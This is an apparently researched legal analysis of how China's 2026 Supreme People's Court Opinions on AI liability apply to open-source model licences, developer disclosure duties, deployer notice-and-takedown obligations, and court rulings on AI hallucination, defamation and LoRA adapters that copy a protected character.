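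Alibaba's licence uses "AI Work Assistant" to mean coding and office software, and gives the company's own products Qoder and QwenWork as examples. The term does not cover translation tools or shopping services. The estate agents in the rental example could probably run their chatbot on Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max without paying, since they offer advice on flats rather than access to a model or an office assistant. They would have needed written permission before using MiniMax M2.7, however small their business.

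Accounts of the Kimi K3 licence conflict. The summary above You Yunting's article lists the model with DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.3 under "MIT and other standard licences", which would make it free for everyone. But in the article, he counts five clauses in the Kimi K3 licence and only two paragraphs in DeepSeek-R1's standard MIT text. The commercial condition that Zhou Yixiao describes would help explain the extra length. You Yunting found no restrictions in the licence, but he was looking for bans on dangerous uses, so his finding does not contradict Zhou's account. Zhou's account is more detailed and fits the other evidence better, so it is safer to follow.

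Companies also change their terms from one release to the next. In 2023 Alibaba required services with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission to use its first Qwen model. It later moved many models to Apache 2.0 and has now brought conditions back for the most capable ones. Zhipu limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research, then allowed free commercial use after registration, and now uses the MIT licence. A court would therefore have to look at the licence for the exact version that caused the harm, rather than rely on the name of the company or model family.

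### Are these licences open source?

A release must be both free and open-source to qualify, and some of these licences may not count as open-source. The most widely used definition, maintained by the US non-profit Open Source Initiative, rules out licences that discriminate against particular groups of users or fields of business. Bans on commercial use and conditions that apply only to large hosting companies both discriminate in this way. The licence for MiniMax's video model H3 departs from the definition in another way, by excluding the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

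Companies had made similar licence changes for ordinary software before. Zhou Yixiao notes that since 2018, MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have changed their licences because cloud companies were selling hosted versions of their products without paying them.

Whether a model counts as open source can be disputed even if it has an MIT licence. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI that also requires developers to release the training code and detailed information about the training data. A company that publishes only weights and the program that runs them does not meet it. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report hosted by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says that people disagree considerably about what "open-source AI" means, and links such questions to differences in how AI models and traditional software develop.

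Chinese courts do not have to follow an American organisation's definition of open source, and the Opinions seem to use a looser one. The court made restrictions on rights a factor in the balancing rule, so it must have expected some open-source licences to contain more than the usual restrictions. Otherwise the factor would rarely matter. On this view, Kimi K3 can be open-source in the court's sense despite its revenue condition. MiniMax M2.7 is a weaker candidate because its licence forbids all commercial use without permission, which removes much of what people normally expect from open source.

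### Free for whom?

If Kimi K3 is open-source, a court still has to decide whether it is free. Neither of the two simple answers fits the drafters' reasons very well. If the court treated the whole release as commercial because some users pay, a student's misuse of Kimi K3 would fall outside the exemption merely because Microsoft might one day pay for it. If the court treated the release as free because anyone can download it, Moonshot would be protected as a "free" supplier even when it was taking a share of the revenue from the service that did the harm.

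A better approach is to ask whether the person whose use caused the harm received the release for free. If a small company below the threshold misuses the model, Moonshot has earned nothing from it and has no control over it, whereas Moonshot has received licence income from a paying hosting company and may also have some influence over it. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. According to Zhou Yixiao, its chief executive described payment as covering help with deployment and early access to the next model. A supplier that helps set up a customer's system is much better placed to notice problems than one that only publishes files for strangers to download.

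This user-by-user approach also treats unauthorised use sensibly. If a company used MiniMax M2.7 commercially without permission, MiniMax would have forbidden the use and neither earned from it nor controlled it, which would count in its favour. However, the exemption's wording does not clearly require assessing each user separately, and a judge could reasonably take "free" to describe the release as a whole.

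### Five releases compared

The table applies both tests to five kinds of release, assuming the supplier has properly explained the functions and risks. The wording establishes only that the exemption requires code modules and a free release, and that the balancing rule requires neither. The entries on weights, revenue thresholds and paid services are interpretations of that wording.

| Release | Some code modules? | Free? | Likely route to relief |
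|---|---|---|---|
| Inference library | Yes | Yes | Code-module exemption |
| LoRA adapter | A part, but perhaps not code | Yes, if nobody pays | Exemption arguable, otherwise balancing rule |
| Complete model under the MIT licence | Probably not | Yes | Balancing rule |
| Complete model with a revenue threshold | Probably not | Probably, for users who owe nothing | Balancing rule |
| Free model whose maker sells paid access | Probably not | Probably, for downloaded copies | Balancing rule for downloads, neither for the paid service |

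**An inference library** is the program that loads a model's weights and does the calculations that turn a question into an answer. It is code that does one job, and people who build AI software need it. If someone uses a free library to run a face-swapping model and publishes fake nudes of a colleague, the library's developer has about as strong a claim to the exemption as any developer could. The court did not limit the exemption to small developers, so a large company's free library qualifies on the same terms. If the company charges large businesses for a licence but gives the library to most people for free, it faces the same question as Moonshot about whether its release counts as "free".

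**A LoRA adapter** is a small file of extra parameters that changes how an existing model behaves. Its maker trains these parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter is plainly a part, because it does nothing without the base model. But it consists of parameters, so a judge who thinks weights are not code would have to exclude it. This makes the adapter a useful test of the narrow reading. If a court accepted an adapter as a code module, it could no longer exclude complete models on the ground that weights are not code, and would have to rely on the word "some" alone.

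The adapter's purpose also matters, because one that gives pictures a watercolour style has many harmless uses, while one trained on photographs of a particular actress exists to produce pictures of her. Under the Opinions, as 人民法院报 summarises them, a person infringes someone's personality rights by using AI to create a recognisable digital likeness without consent and then using or publishing it. If the adapter's maker published sample pictures of the actress to advertise it, the maker infringed her rights directly, and the exemption would not protect the maker from that claim.

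**A complete model under the MIT licence**, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, easily passes the test of being free, but it is less clear whether it counts as code modules. The developer may still be able to use the exemption for the program that loads the model, since that program is code in the ordinary sense. The developer could ask for the exemption if an attacker exploited a flaw in that program to steal files from someone's computer, but would probably have to rely on the balancing rule if the model itself wrote a false accusation.

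**A complete model with a revenue threshold**, such as Kimi K3, has the same difficulty and may also not count as free. Zhou Yixiao thinks the revenue conditions currently affect only the larger platforms in China, such as Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu's cloud business, so a developer sued over a small company's chatbot could show that it neither received nor expected payment from that company. The threshold would not rule out relief under the balancing rule, though a judge could ask what control the developer kept over the larger users.

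**A free model whose maker sells paid access** is often MIT-licensed too. DeepSeek V4-Pro is one example. DeepSeek charges customers 27 yuan per million output tokens at peak hours to run it for them. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) A hospital that downloads V4-Pro and runs it on its own computers pays DeepSeek nothing, so its copy is free on every reading except the strictest. A customer who pays to use V4-Pro on DeepSeek's computers is buying a service. If that service causes harm, DeepSeek cannot rely on the free download, because the customer never used it.

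It is harder to say whether a model counts as free when the developer is paid to install it. Zhipu earned 534 million yuan of its 724 million yuan revenue in 2025 by installing models on customers' own systems. If a bank paid Zhipu to install a model that the bank could have downloaded for free, Zhipu could argue that the model itself was still free, since the weights are the same and it may have charged only for its labour. But Zhipu knew who the customer was, probably knew what the bank wanted the model for, and was paid to supply a working system. The drafters' reasons for lenience hardly apply to the installed copy, though they still apply to the identical files on a public hosting site.

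## What must a developer disclose, and is a licence disclaimer enough?

A supplier can claim the code-module exemption only if it has publicly explained what the module does and what safety risks it carries. The supplier of a complete model probably has to rely on the balancing rule, which has a looser disclosure requirement because the court weighs how much the supplier disclosed. Nearly every open-source licence disclaims all of the developer's responsibility for the software, but this disclaimer is almost certainly not sufficient disclosure.

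### What the explanation has to contain

The supplier must "publicly explain its functions and safety risks". "Its" refers to the module, so the explanation has to be about that particular module. A statement such as "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough, because it is true of every language model.

The easier half of disclosure is describing the module's functions, meaning what it does and, ideally, what it is for. You Yunting points out that without such a description a court cannot judge whether a deployer used the software in a way its developer could reasonably have expected. If the Hangzhou laboratory had described its model as a writing aid, it could argue that the estate agents went well beyond that purpose by letting tenants use it to check up on landlords. It could not argue this if it had advertised the model as an assistant for every question.

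"Safety risks" covers more than the English suggests, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. For an inference library, the main risk may be a flaw that lets an attacker steal files. For a chat model, it may be making false statements about real people or helping a user commit a crime.

The court did not say whether a supplier must explain only the risks it knew about. A developer cannot describe a risk that no one has discovered, and would not be at fault for harm it could not have foreseen. The difficult case is a risk that the developer missed but ordinary testing would have revealed. If ignorance were an excuse, the developers who tested least would have the least to disclose and would still get the exemption. A court can avoid this by expecting the supplier to explain the risks a reasonably careful developer would have known about.

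In its announcement, the Supreme People's Court named face-swapping, voice imitation, AI hallucination (false output stated as fact) and the exposure of people's private details online among the problems of wide public concern. Developers will now find these risks very hard to overlook. Since 7 September 2026, the developer of a voice model, for example, can hardly argue that it did not foresee impersonation.

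It is also unclear whether the supplier must have explained the specific risk that led to the harm. The wording does not require this, but otherwise a supplier could warn about deepfakes, stay silent about a known security flaw, and still claim the exemption when an attacker used the flaw. It seems sensible to require that the warning cover the type of harm that occurred. A warning that the model invents facts about real people should then cover the landlord's invented fraud conviction, even if the laboratory did not foresee that particular case.

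A developer can disclose a weakness in a model's safeguards by describing the kind of attack and how often it worked, without publishing the exact prompt. Publishing the prompt would also explain the risk, but it would show readers how to carry out the attack.

The condition does not require the supplier to publish its training data. The rule on evidence in copyright cases does cover training data, and Xiao Youdan, in 安's report, calls it a compulsory disclosure duty that lets courts see into AI's "black box". But that duty arises only in a lawsuit, and the information goes to the judge. The open-source provision concerns disclosure to the public, so meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other.

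### Where, when and in which language?

The court left all of this to judges. "Publicly" presumably means that anyone can find the explanation without asking for it or signing anything. A licence, a model card, a technical report and a page on the company's website could all qualify. But a warning on page 60 of a technical report is easy to miss, even though it is public.

A Hangzhou case gives some idea of how courts think about prominence. 浙江法治报 (2026) reports that in June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's own admissions information, its reply acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999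 yuan.

The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a promise, either for itself or for the company that runs it. It agreed with the company that it had taken reasonable care and dismissed the claim, partly because the company had warned users on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen about the limits of AI output. The court expected more direct warnings where a user's major interests are at stake.

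The company in that case controlled the screen Liang was reading, but the Hangzhou laboratory in the rental example cannot put a warning on the estate agents' chatbot. The closest equivalent would be a prominent statement on the page where people download the model.

Zhao Jingwu describes the exemption as protecting suppliers who explained the functions and risks "beforehand", and 人民法院报 summarises it as covering those who have "already" explained them. The provision contains neither word, but both fit its purpose, since a warning published after the injury could not have prevented it.

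The provision does not expressly require developers to update their disclosures when risks come to light after release. By comparison, Article 1206 of the Civil Code requires manufacturers who discover a defect in a product already on the market to take remedial steps, such as stopping sales, issuing warnings or recalling the product. An open-source developer cannot recall copies, but it can still warn people. If a developer learns in March that its module leaks passwords, leaves the old description unchanged, and someone suffers a loss in June, a judge would have good reason to refuse the exemption, which is discretionary.

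If the developer added a warning in March, people who downloaded the module in February might never see it. The fairest approach would be to ask what the developer knew or should have known in February, and whether it published the new warning promptly. Hosting sites that keep a dated history of every change make this fairly easy to prove. The history also shows if a developer quietly removed a warning.

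The provision does not specify a language either. A developer can use an English explanation as evidence in a Chinese court if it supplies a translation, but that does not show that the explanation helped the people who needed it. Programmers are used to English documentation, but the staff of a small estate agency may not be, and the agency decides what the chatbot does. Publishing in both Chinese and English takes little effort and avoids a dispute over whether users could understand the explanation.

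### Why a disclaimer is not a disclosure

The MIT licence, which the laboratory might well have used, offers the software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". It also disclaims the authors' liability for any claim, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. This disclaimer is about who pays if something goes wrong.

A disclosure describes what can go wrong. The laboratory might write that in its tests the model invented criminal records for some of the people it was asked about, and that nobody should use it for background checks without checking official records. The estate agents could then block questions about named landlords. The words "as is" would give them nothing to act on, because the same words appear on calculators, games and voice-cloning tools.

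You Yunting draws the same distinction. He reads the condition as a positive duty to inform people, for instance that a model hallucinates, may produce infringing content or could help someone make deepfakes. He thinks a developer with only a boilerplate disclaimer would find it very hard to persuade a court to grant an exemption.

His reading fits the rest of the Opinions. Fang Jianzhong writes that the court wants to stop companies from using "technological neutrality" to push responsibility onto others, and a licence that excludes all liability and explains nothing comes close to that. It would also be odd for the court to add a condition that practically every open-source release already met.

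### Whom does a disclaimer bind?

A disclaimer can still protect a developer against some claimants, but which ones depends on whether the licence is a contract. Chinese courts have generally treated open-source licences as contracts.

In 2021 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court heard a claim by the company 罗盒 (Luohe). Luohe had published VirtualApp, a program for running a second copy of a phone app, under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone use and change a program, but those who distribute something built from it must publish their own source code. The defendants had put VirtualApp code into their app and kept the app's source code private. The court treated the GPL as a contract between Luohe and the users of its code. The defendants had broken the licence's terms, so their permission ended and their use infringed Luohe's copyright. The Guangzhou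 Intellectual Property Court took the same view of the GPL later that year, in another claim by Luohe.

The Supreme People's Court dealt with the limits of such a contract in 2023, in a dispute between the technology companies 网经科技 and 亿邦. The defendant argued that the claimant had built its software on GPL code without publishing the result, and so could not complain about copying. The court declined to decide whether the claimant had broken the GPL, because the owners of the GPL code were not parties to the case and a contract concerns only its parties.

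Courts can also consider licences outside contract law. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from Beijing's municipal office for law-based governance, describes a case in which a company had published 200 hours of Mandarin speech recordings under an open licence and another company offered them for download on its own site. The second company said it had followed the licence's rules on attribution and non-commercial use. The Beijing Internet Court treated compliance with the licence as an important factor in judging business ethics. It found unfair competition and awarded 100,000 yuan plus 2,300 yuan in expenses. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision.

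In all these disputes, the licence was invoked against someone who had taken the licensed material or built on it. The landlord in the rental example did neither. Under Article 465 of the Civil Code, a contract binds only its parties unless a statute provides otherwise, so the laboratory's disclaimer cannot remove the landlord's claim.

The wording of Apache 2.0, the licence that Alibaba uses for Qwen3.8-27B, leads to the same result. Under its limitation clause, no contributor is "liable to You", and "You" means the person using the permissions that the licence grants. Another clause requires anyone who passes the software on and offers their own warranty or accepts extra liability to protect the original contributors against claims that result from this. Contributors need this protection because outsiders can sue them.

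The estate agents are in a different position because they downloaded the model under the licence. If they lose customers because of the chatbot's mistakes, the disclaimer could defeat their claim against the laboratory for lost income, although the Civil Code limits such disclaimers.

Under Article 506, a clause is void if it excludes liability for physically injuring the other party, or for damaging their property intentionally or through gross negligence. So a developer who knew that its library deleted users' files, and published it without warning them, could not use an "as is" disclaimer to avoid liability. The Apache clause accommodates this rule by excepting liability that the law requires, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples.

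Articles 496 and 497 add rules for standard terms, which one side prepares in advance for repeated use without negotiation. The side that supplies them must use reasonable means to draw attention to clauses that reduce its liability. If it does not, and the other side therefore fails to notice or understand such a clause, the other side can argue that the clause never became part of the contract. The MIT disclaimer is in capital letters, which helps the developer, but an English-only text helps less against a small Chinese business. A standard clause is also void if it unreasonably excludes the liability of the side that supplied it, though a developer who charged nothing has a good argument that the exclusion was reasonable.

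The Civil Code's rule on gifts is perhaps the closest parallel to the disclosure condition. Under Article 662, someone who gives property away is generally not liable for its defects, but must compensate the recipient for losses if they deliberately concealed a defect or guaranteed there was none. An open-source licence is not quite a gift, since the developer keeps the copyright, but under both rules people who give things away have less liability and must still be honest about known faults.

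### You Yunting's review of four licences

You Yunting compared the licences of four Chinese models on the hosting site Hugging Face with the disclosure condition and the factors in the balancing rule.

| Model | Licence text | Disclaimer | Explanation of functions or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Standard English MIT licence, two paragraphs | Second paragraph | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Three clauses | Third clause | None |
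| Kimi K3 | Five clauses | Fifth clause | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Standard Apache 2.0 licence | Three clauses | None |

You Yunting thought the Qwen licence somewhat better than the others because its disclaimers are fuller. They refuse any warranty, limit liability, and make users themselves responsible for anything they offer for a fee. But he still classed them as purely defensive. A longer disclaimer may better protect the developer against the person who accepted it, but it does not help the developer qualify for the exemption.

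None of the four licences described the model's functions, the settings it suits or the limits of its training data. None mentioned hallucination, infringing output or deepfakes.

He recommended that a licence contain at least eleven items:

- the open-source licence that applies
- core functions
- intended purpose
- limits on the settings in which people may use the software
- known technical limits
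- potential safety and compliance risks
- a way to report flaws and risks
- prohibited uses
- compliance advice for deployers
- requirements for passing the software on
- a disclaimer.

The list goes further than the exemption requires. For the exemption, a supplier needs to explain functions and safety risks, which the items on core functions, technical limits and potential risks would cover. Most of the other items are more useful under the balancing rule, where a judge also considers safety measures and restrictions on rights. A developer short of time should therefore start with the functions and risks, and draft the prohibited uses later.

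You Yunting also explained why companies that spend heavily on training publish such thin licences. Customers' legal departments approve a short, familiar licence quickly, which helps a model spread. Development teams are also used to copying licences written for conventional software, and the industry has not agreed on one designed for AI risks. He expected Chinese model companies to update their terms soon.

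The court requires a public explanation but does not require it to be in the licence. You Yunting's review showed only that these four licences contain no disclosure. The developers may have described the risks elsewhere, such as in a model card or a research paper.

There is a good argument for putting the explanation in a model card instead of the licence. If a company added nine clauses of its own to the MIT text, the result would no longer be the MIT licence, and every customer's lawyers would have to read it. The company would lose the quick approval that made the short text attractive. A model card is also easier to update when someone finds a new risk.

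The argument for using the licence is that anyone who passes on MIT-licensed software must include the licence text. A later developer who republishes the model may leave out the original model card, so the next user would receive the disclaimer without the warnings. One solution is to keep the standard licence, put the explanation in a separate file beside the weights, and ask later developers to keep that file. You Yunting's items on deployers and redistribution would fit well in it.

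### What DeepSeek published outside its licence

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the choice of document matters. DeepSeek released the model with a model card in January 2025 and published a paper on it in *Nature* that September.

| | MIT licence | Original model card | *Nature* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Permits any use | Research and commercial use, including training other models | Problems that need step-by-step reasoning, such as mathematics and programming |
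| Known limits | None | Endless repetition or incoherent text at the wrong settings | Mixing of languages, sensitivity to how users phrase a prompt, no use of tools such as search engines |
| Misuse risks | None | None | People can get round the safeguards to obtain dangerous content, or weaken them by further training |

The paper counts as real disclosure. DeepSeek warned that an attacker might obtain plans for making explosives, for example, and acknowledged that R1's better reasoning could make such plans more practical. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when combined with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. This matters particularly to deployers, because the downloaded weights do not automatically come with that system.

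You Yunting was right about the licence, but a court that read only the licence would underestimate how much DeepSeek told the public. Anyone assessing GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B would also need to look beyond the licence before concluding that their developers have failed to meet the condition.

R1's record also has weaknesses. The discussion of misuse came eight months after the release, too late for anyone harmed in the spring of 2025. It was published in English in a scientific journal, where a small business is unlikely to look. It concentrates on dangerous content, so it would help DeepSeek less in a case like the landlord's, where the harm came from a false statement about a real person. A short notice on the download page, with a link to the paper, would fix most of this.

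### A good and a bad disclosure for a voice model

Suppose a company gives away a voice-cloning model that a court would treat as a code module, and a fraudster uses it to make a well-known singer appear to recommend a health supplement. Article 4 of the Opinions covers this kind of imitation. Si Yanli explained in 中国青年报 that using someone's voice as training material without consent, and imitating it so that listeners can recognise the person, infringes that person's rights in their voice.

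The singer sues the fraudster and the company. The table shows two explanations, with invented details, the company might have published before the fraud.

| Subject | Would probably fail | Would plausibly satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | "Advanced speech synthesis" | Copies a speaker's voice from a ten-second recording and reads out any text in it |
| Intended use | "Research and entertainment" | Narration and speech aids, with the speaker's written consent |
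| Known limits | None | Listeners took 70 of 100 copies for the real speaker; the hidden marker that identifies a copy disappears when someone compresses the file |
| Misuse risks | "Users must obey the law" | Scam calls from fake relatives, fake celebrity advertisements, invented statements, and attacks on banks that identify customers by voice |
| Advice to deployers | None | Check consent before accepting a recording, label the output and keep records |
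| Later discoveries | None | Dated list of new risks and an address for reports |
| Liability | "The authors accept no responsibility" | The same disclaimer, under its own heading |

"Advanced speech synthesis" could also describe the voice in a satnav, so someone who read the weak version would not learn that the model copies real people, which is its main function and its main danger. The instruction to obey the law identifies no risk. With the better version, a website that offers the model to the public knows that it should check for consent, and a court can reasonably blame the website if it doesn't.

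A company could leave the advice to deployers out of the better version and still have a fair claim to the exemption, because the court asked only for disclosure of functions and safety risks. The test result and the weakness of the marker matter more, because a deployer could not easily discover them alone. A company that knew the marker was fragile but advertised it as protection against fakes would have misled the people who relied on it.

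The company's other conduct has to match its explanation of the risks. If its download page warned against impersonation while its promotional video featured cloned celebrities, a judge could conclude that the warning was not sincere. If the company had trained the model on the singer's recordings without permission so that it could imitate her, she could have a claim over the company's own conduct, and explaining the risks would not be a defence.

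Like the landlord, the singer and the people who bought the supplement rely on a website or another deployer to read the explanation and act on it. According to 中国青年报, Zhou Jiahai said of celebrity impersonation that the law cannot expect every consumer to have sharp eyes. When the fraudster downloads the model and runs it at home, there is no other deployer to act on the explanation. A judge might then ask whether the company could cheaply have made the marker survive compression and, if so, could refuse the exemption.

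## What is expected of those who adapt, host or deploy an open model?

The deployer is best placed to act on a laboratory's published warnings, because it runs the model and can change what users see. A developer that trains the model further controls what that training adds, and a hosting site controls which files it stores and promotes. Chinese courts had decided disputes over all these activities before 7 September 2026. In Article 7 of the Opinions, the Supreme People's Court then added a rule specifically for companies that offer generative AI services.

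### The deployer's duties under Article 7

In the heading of Article 7, the Supreme People's Court instructs judges to be cautious in finding these companies liable. The article first covers harmful output that no user sought. If such output violates someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, the injured person can notify the company that runs the service. The company becomes liable if it then fails to promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content.

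The landlord's case is of this kind, because the tenant asked an honest question and the chatbot invented a fraud conviction. The estate agents would owe compensation if they received the landlord's notice and left the chatbot unchanged. A tenant who lost money because the chatbot misstated the usual deposit could not use this rule, because no personality right is involved. That tenant would have to prove fault under Article 3.

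Suppose instead that a rival told the chatbot to write a fake news report about the landlord's conviction. Under Article 7, a user who maliciously induces a model to produce infringing content is liable for the harm, and the estate agents also become liable if they fail to act after a notice. The court gives blocking the instructions that produced the content as an example of a necessary measure here, but not when the user asked an honest question. This difference is sensible because blocking requests for fake news reports does not harm honest users, while blocking every question about whether a landlord is reliable would make the chatbot much less useful.

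Proving that a user acted maliciously will often depend on the chat log, which the deployer holds. As 程 explains, when a party holds electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may accept the other side's claim that the data would have hurt the refusing party's case. So a deployer that wants to blame a user should keep its logs.

The notice must contain the injured person's real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement, which does not have to prove the whole case. The landlord could send a screenshot showing the question, the answer and the date, and an official certificate of no criminal record. The landlord should send the notice to the estate agents, because the Hangzhou laboratory cannot change the agents' copy of the model.

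**The measures** are less clear, because the court did not define "promptly" or "necessary". The estate agents could use a filter to check each answer for the landlord's name before the tenant sees it, instruct the model not to comment on named people, or retrain it. Writing about AI platforms' copyright liability, law professor Xiong Qi thinks necessary measures can include changing a model's parameters when a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content (*生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, 2025). Retraining is slow and can have side effects, so a filter should usually be enough for a single false statement about one person.

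A filter can still fail, because a language model may repeat the same invented accusation in different words. Holding the estate agents liable for every recurrence would be unreasonable, since the court asks for necessary measures rather than a guarantee. But if the landlord reports the accusation again, the estate agents know that their filter does not work, and a judge can expect a stronger one.

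Stopping the output also does nothing for people who have already read it. Xu Wei's *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), on compensation for AI output, suggests that providers send a correction to the users who saw the false content or publish corrections on a dedicated page. The estate agents could send corrections if their logs show who asked about the landlord.

An injured person can apply for an injunction under Article 8 if waiting for a trial would cause harm that is difficult to repair. Si Yanli gave the example of someone whose face appears in AI-made sexual rumours, according to 中国青年报. The court can order an AI service provider to take measures at once, but Shen Weixing told 央视新闻 that these measures must not go beyond what is necessary.

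### Can a deployer wait for a notice?

The notice rule comes from Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which already applied to online platforms. 人民法院报 reports that the drafting group thought it suitable for generative AI because the parties, values and circumstances closely resemble those in ordinary online infringement. The comparison works well for malicious users, who resemble people posting lies on a forum. It is weaker for hallucinations, because the estate agents' own chatbot wrote the accusation, whereas a forum does not write its users' posts. Zhou Jiahai's point that no company can check every answer in advance is a better justification for applying the rule to hallucinations.

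However, a deployer would be unwise to wait for complaints. The adjudication committee warned that courts might still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a service provider jointly liable with a user if it knew or should have known of the user's infringement and failed to take necessary measures. Lawyers call this the red flag rule because it applies when the infringement is obvious. The Opinions have no separate article on the rule, but the drafters discuss it in their commentary.

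The red flag rule suits cases involving malicious users better than cases involving hallucinations. The tenant did nothing wrong by asking about the landlord, so there is no infringing user with whom the estate agents could be jointly liable. A judge could instead apply Article 3 and find the agents careless for continuing to offer a chatbot for checking landlords after tests showed that it invented convictions. Article 7 makes a company liable for ignoring a notice, but it does not exempt companies that received no notice.

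### Does it help that someone else made the model?

The estate agents are probably providers under Article 7, even though they only downloaded a model that other people had trained. Article 7 has no exception for this. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to offer such services, including through a programming interface. Article 7 uses the same term, and a court would probably read it the same way.

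The open-source provision does not help companies that run an open model either, since they supply no open-source software. The drafters' point about control counts against them, because they can see the questions, filter the answers and switch the chatbot off. They also have more control than a company that rents access to a closed model, since they hold the weights and could retrain the model. A court that followed Xiong's view of necessary measures could therefore require more of them, at least if they have the staff to do the work.

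Several of the eight cases in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) involve companies that relied on other people's AI. In one, a video creator surnamed Liao sued a company that had turned Liao's videos into face-swapping templates for paying members. The company argued that a third party provided the face-swapping technology and that it had not processed Liao's personal information. The court disagreed, because the company had collected videos showing Liao's face and put them through the swapping process without consent. It ordered the company to apologize in writing and pay compensation.

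The result was milder in another case in the collection, in which a voice actor surnamed Yin discovered that a text-to-speech product imitated Yin's voice. A software company had built the product from one of Yin's recordings, and a platform operator had bought access to it and used it unchanged. The court found that the operator was not at fault and owed no damages, but still had to apologise. A deployer of an open voice model could also argue that it was not at fault if nothing about the model suggested that it copied a real person, but that argument would fail once the person sent a notice.

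In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a copyright case about the Japanese superhero Ultraman. A website offered AI pictures through an interface to another company's model, and users could generate pictures of Ultraman with it. The court held the website's operator liable for 10,000 yuan and ordered it to stop ordinary prompts from producing such pictures. It refused to order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. A deployer thus has to take the measures within its own power, but a court will not order it to take those that fall to the original developer.

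### The two hallucination rulings

In its report on the drafting, 人民法院报 mentions two rulings on AI hallucination that attracted wide attention. A court cleared the provider in one and held the provider liable in the other.

The provider won in the Hangzhou case, in which a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product. The no-fault rules for defective products therefore did not apply, and the user had to show both fault and harm. According to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court counted the company's warnings and its use of common industry measures to improve accuracy in its favour. Neither side appealed, the lawyer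 Ivy Liang notes, so the ruling is final. Accounts date it to December 2025 or January 2026.

The Hangzhou company ran a model it had built, but a company running somebody else's model would face the same test and might find it harder to pass. For instance, a deployer that downloads DeepSeek's weights without DeepSeek's risk-control system and adds no safeguards of its own may lack the common technical measures that helped the Hangzhou company.

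A court found Baidu liable for defamation and ordered it to apologise after its AI answer feature falsely stated that a lawyer had a criminal conviction. The source is the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) probably covers the same dispute. It reports that the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held a provider responsible for false AI output that damaged a person's reputation, but did not impose no-fault liability.

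The two outcomes are consistent. The Hangzhou user had read, or could have read, the warnings and could check the answer on the university's website. The lawyer, like the landlord, was a third party, and a warning on a chat screen does little to protect third parties.

The Opinions would probably not have changed the Hangzhou result. The wrong campus information did not violate a personality right, so Article 7 would not apply, and the court would examine fault under Article 3, much as it examined fault before. The result of the lawyer's case against Baidu is less certain. Under Article 7, a judge would first ask whether the lawyer had notified Baidu and how quickly the company had acted. If Baidu had ignored a complaint, it would lose again. If the lawyer had sued without complaining first, Baidu would have a better defence than before, unless the error was obvious or the company had otherwise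 been careless.

The remedy might also be different. Xu argues that courts should stop ordering apologies for AI output and rely on corrections instead. A correction that reached everyone who had seen the false answer might well help the lawyer more than an apology from Baidu.

### Later developers and the character adapters

The most useful rulings on later developers concern LoRA adapters that make an image model draw a protected character. Courts in Hangzhou and Shanghai decided the two leading cases, both before the Opinions.

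| | Ultraman (Hangzhou) | Medusa (Shanghai) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | 25 September 2024 | 3 November 2025 |
| Appeal | Upheld, 30 December 2024 | Upheld, 2026 |
| Whom the rights holder sued | The platform | The user and the platform |
| Result for the user | None, not sued | Liable, 50,000 yuan |
| Result for the platform | Liable, 30,000 yuan including costs | Not liable |

A user surnamed Li took images of the character Medusa from the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, trained adapters on them and published the adapters on an image-generation platform. *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* summarises the rights holder's claim that other users could then type a prompt and obtain pictures identical or very similar to the character.

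The Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai found that Li had acted for commercial purposes. It held that Li had copied the character's original features while extracting the images and while training, publishing and using the adapter. Li had also spread albums and short videos online. The court ordered Li to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

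MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (May 2026) described an appeal that matches the Medusa case in its facts and in the outcome for both the user and the platform, and it is almost certainly the same case. The appeal would have gone to the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court, which hears copyright appeals from the city's district courts.

The code-module exemption would not have protected Li, who infringed copyright by making and publishing the adapter. The copyright article in the Opinions would probably lead to the same result. Li Jian told reporters that judges should consider who "fed" the training data to the system, according to 中国青年报, and in this case the user did. The copyright article also makes users liable for generating a work substantially similar to an earlier one that they knew or should have known about, unless a defence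 such as fair use applies. That rule could also apply to people who downloaded the Medusa adapter to make their own pictures of her.

The Opinions do not settle whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, but the Jinshan court counted copying during training as part of Li's infringement. A future ruling that allows training might not help someone like Li. One argument for allowing it, which 安 reports from the drafters' commentary, is that training resembles human learning and does not usually reproduce the works. That may be true of a general model trained on millions of pictures, but an adapter trained to draw Medusa is useful because it reproduces her.

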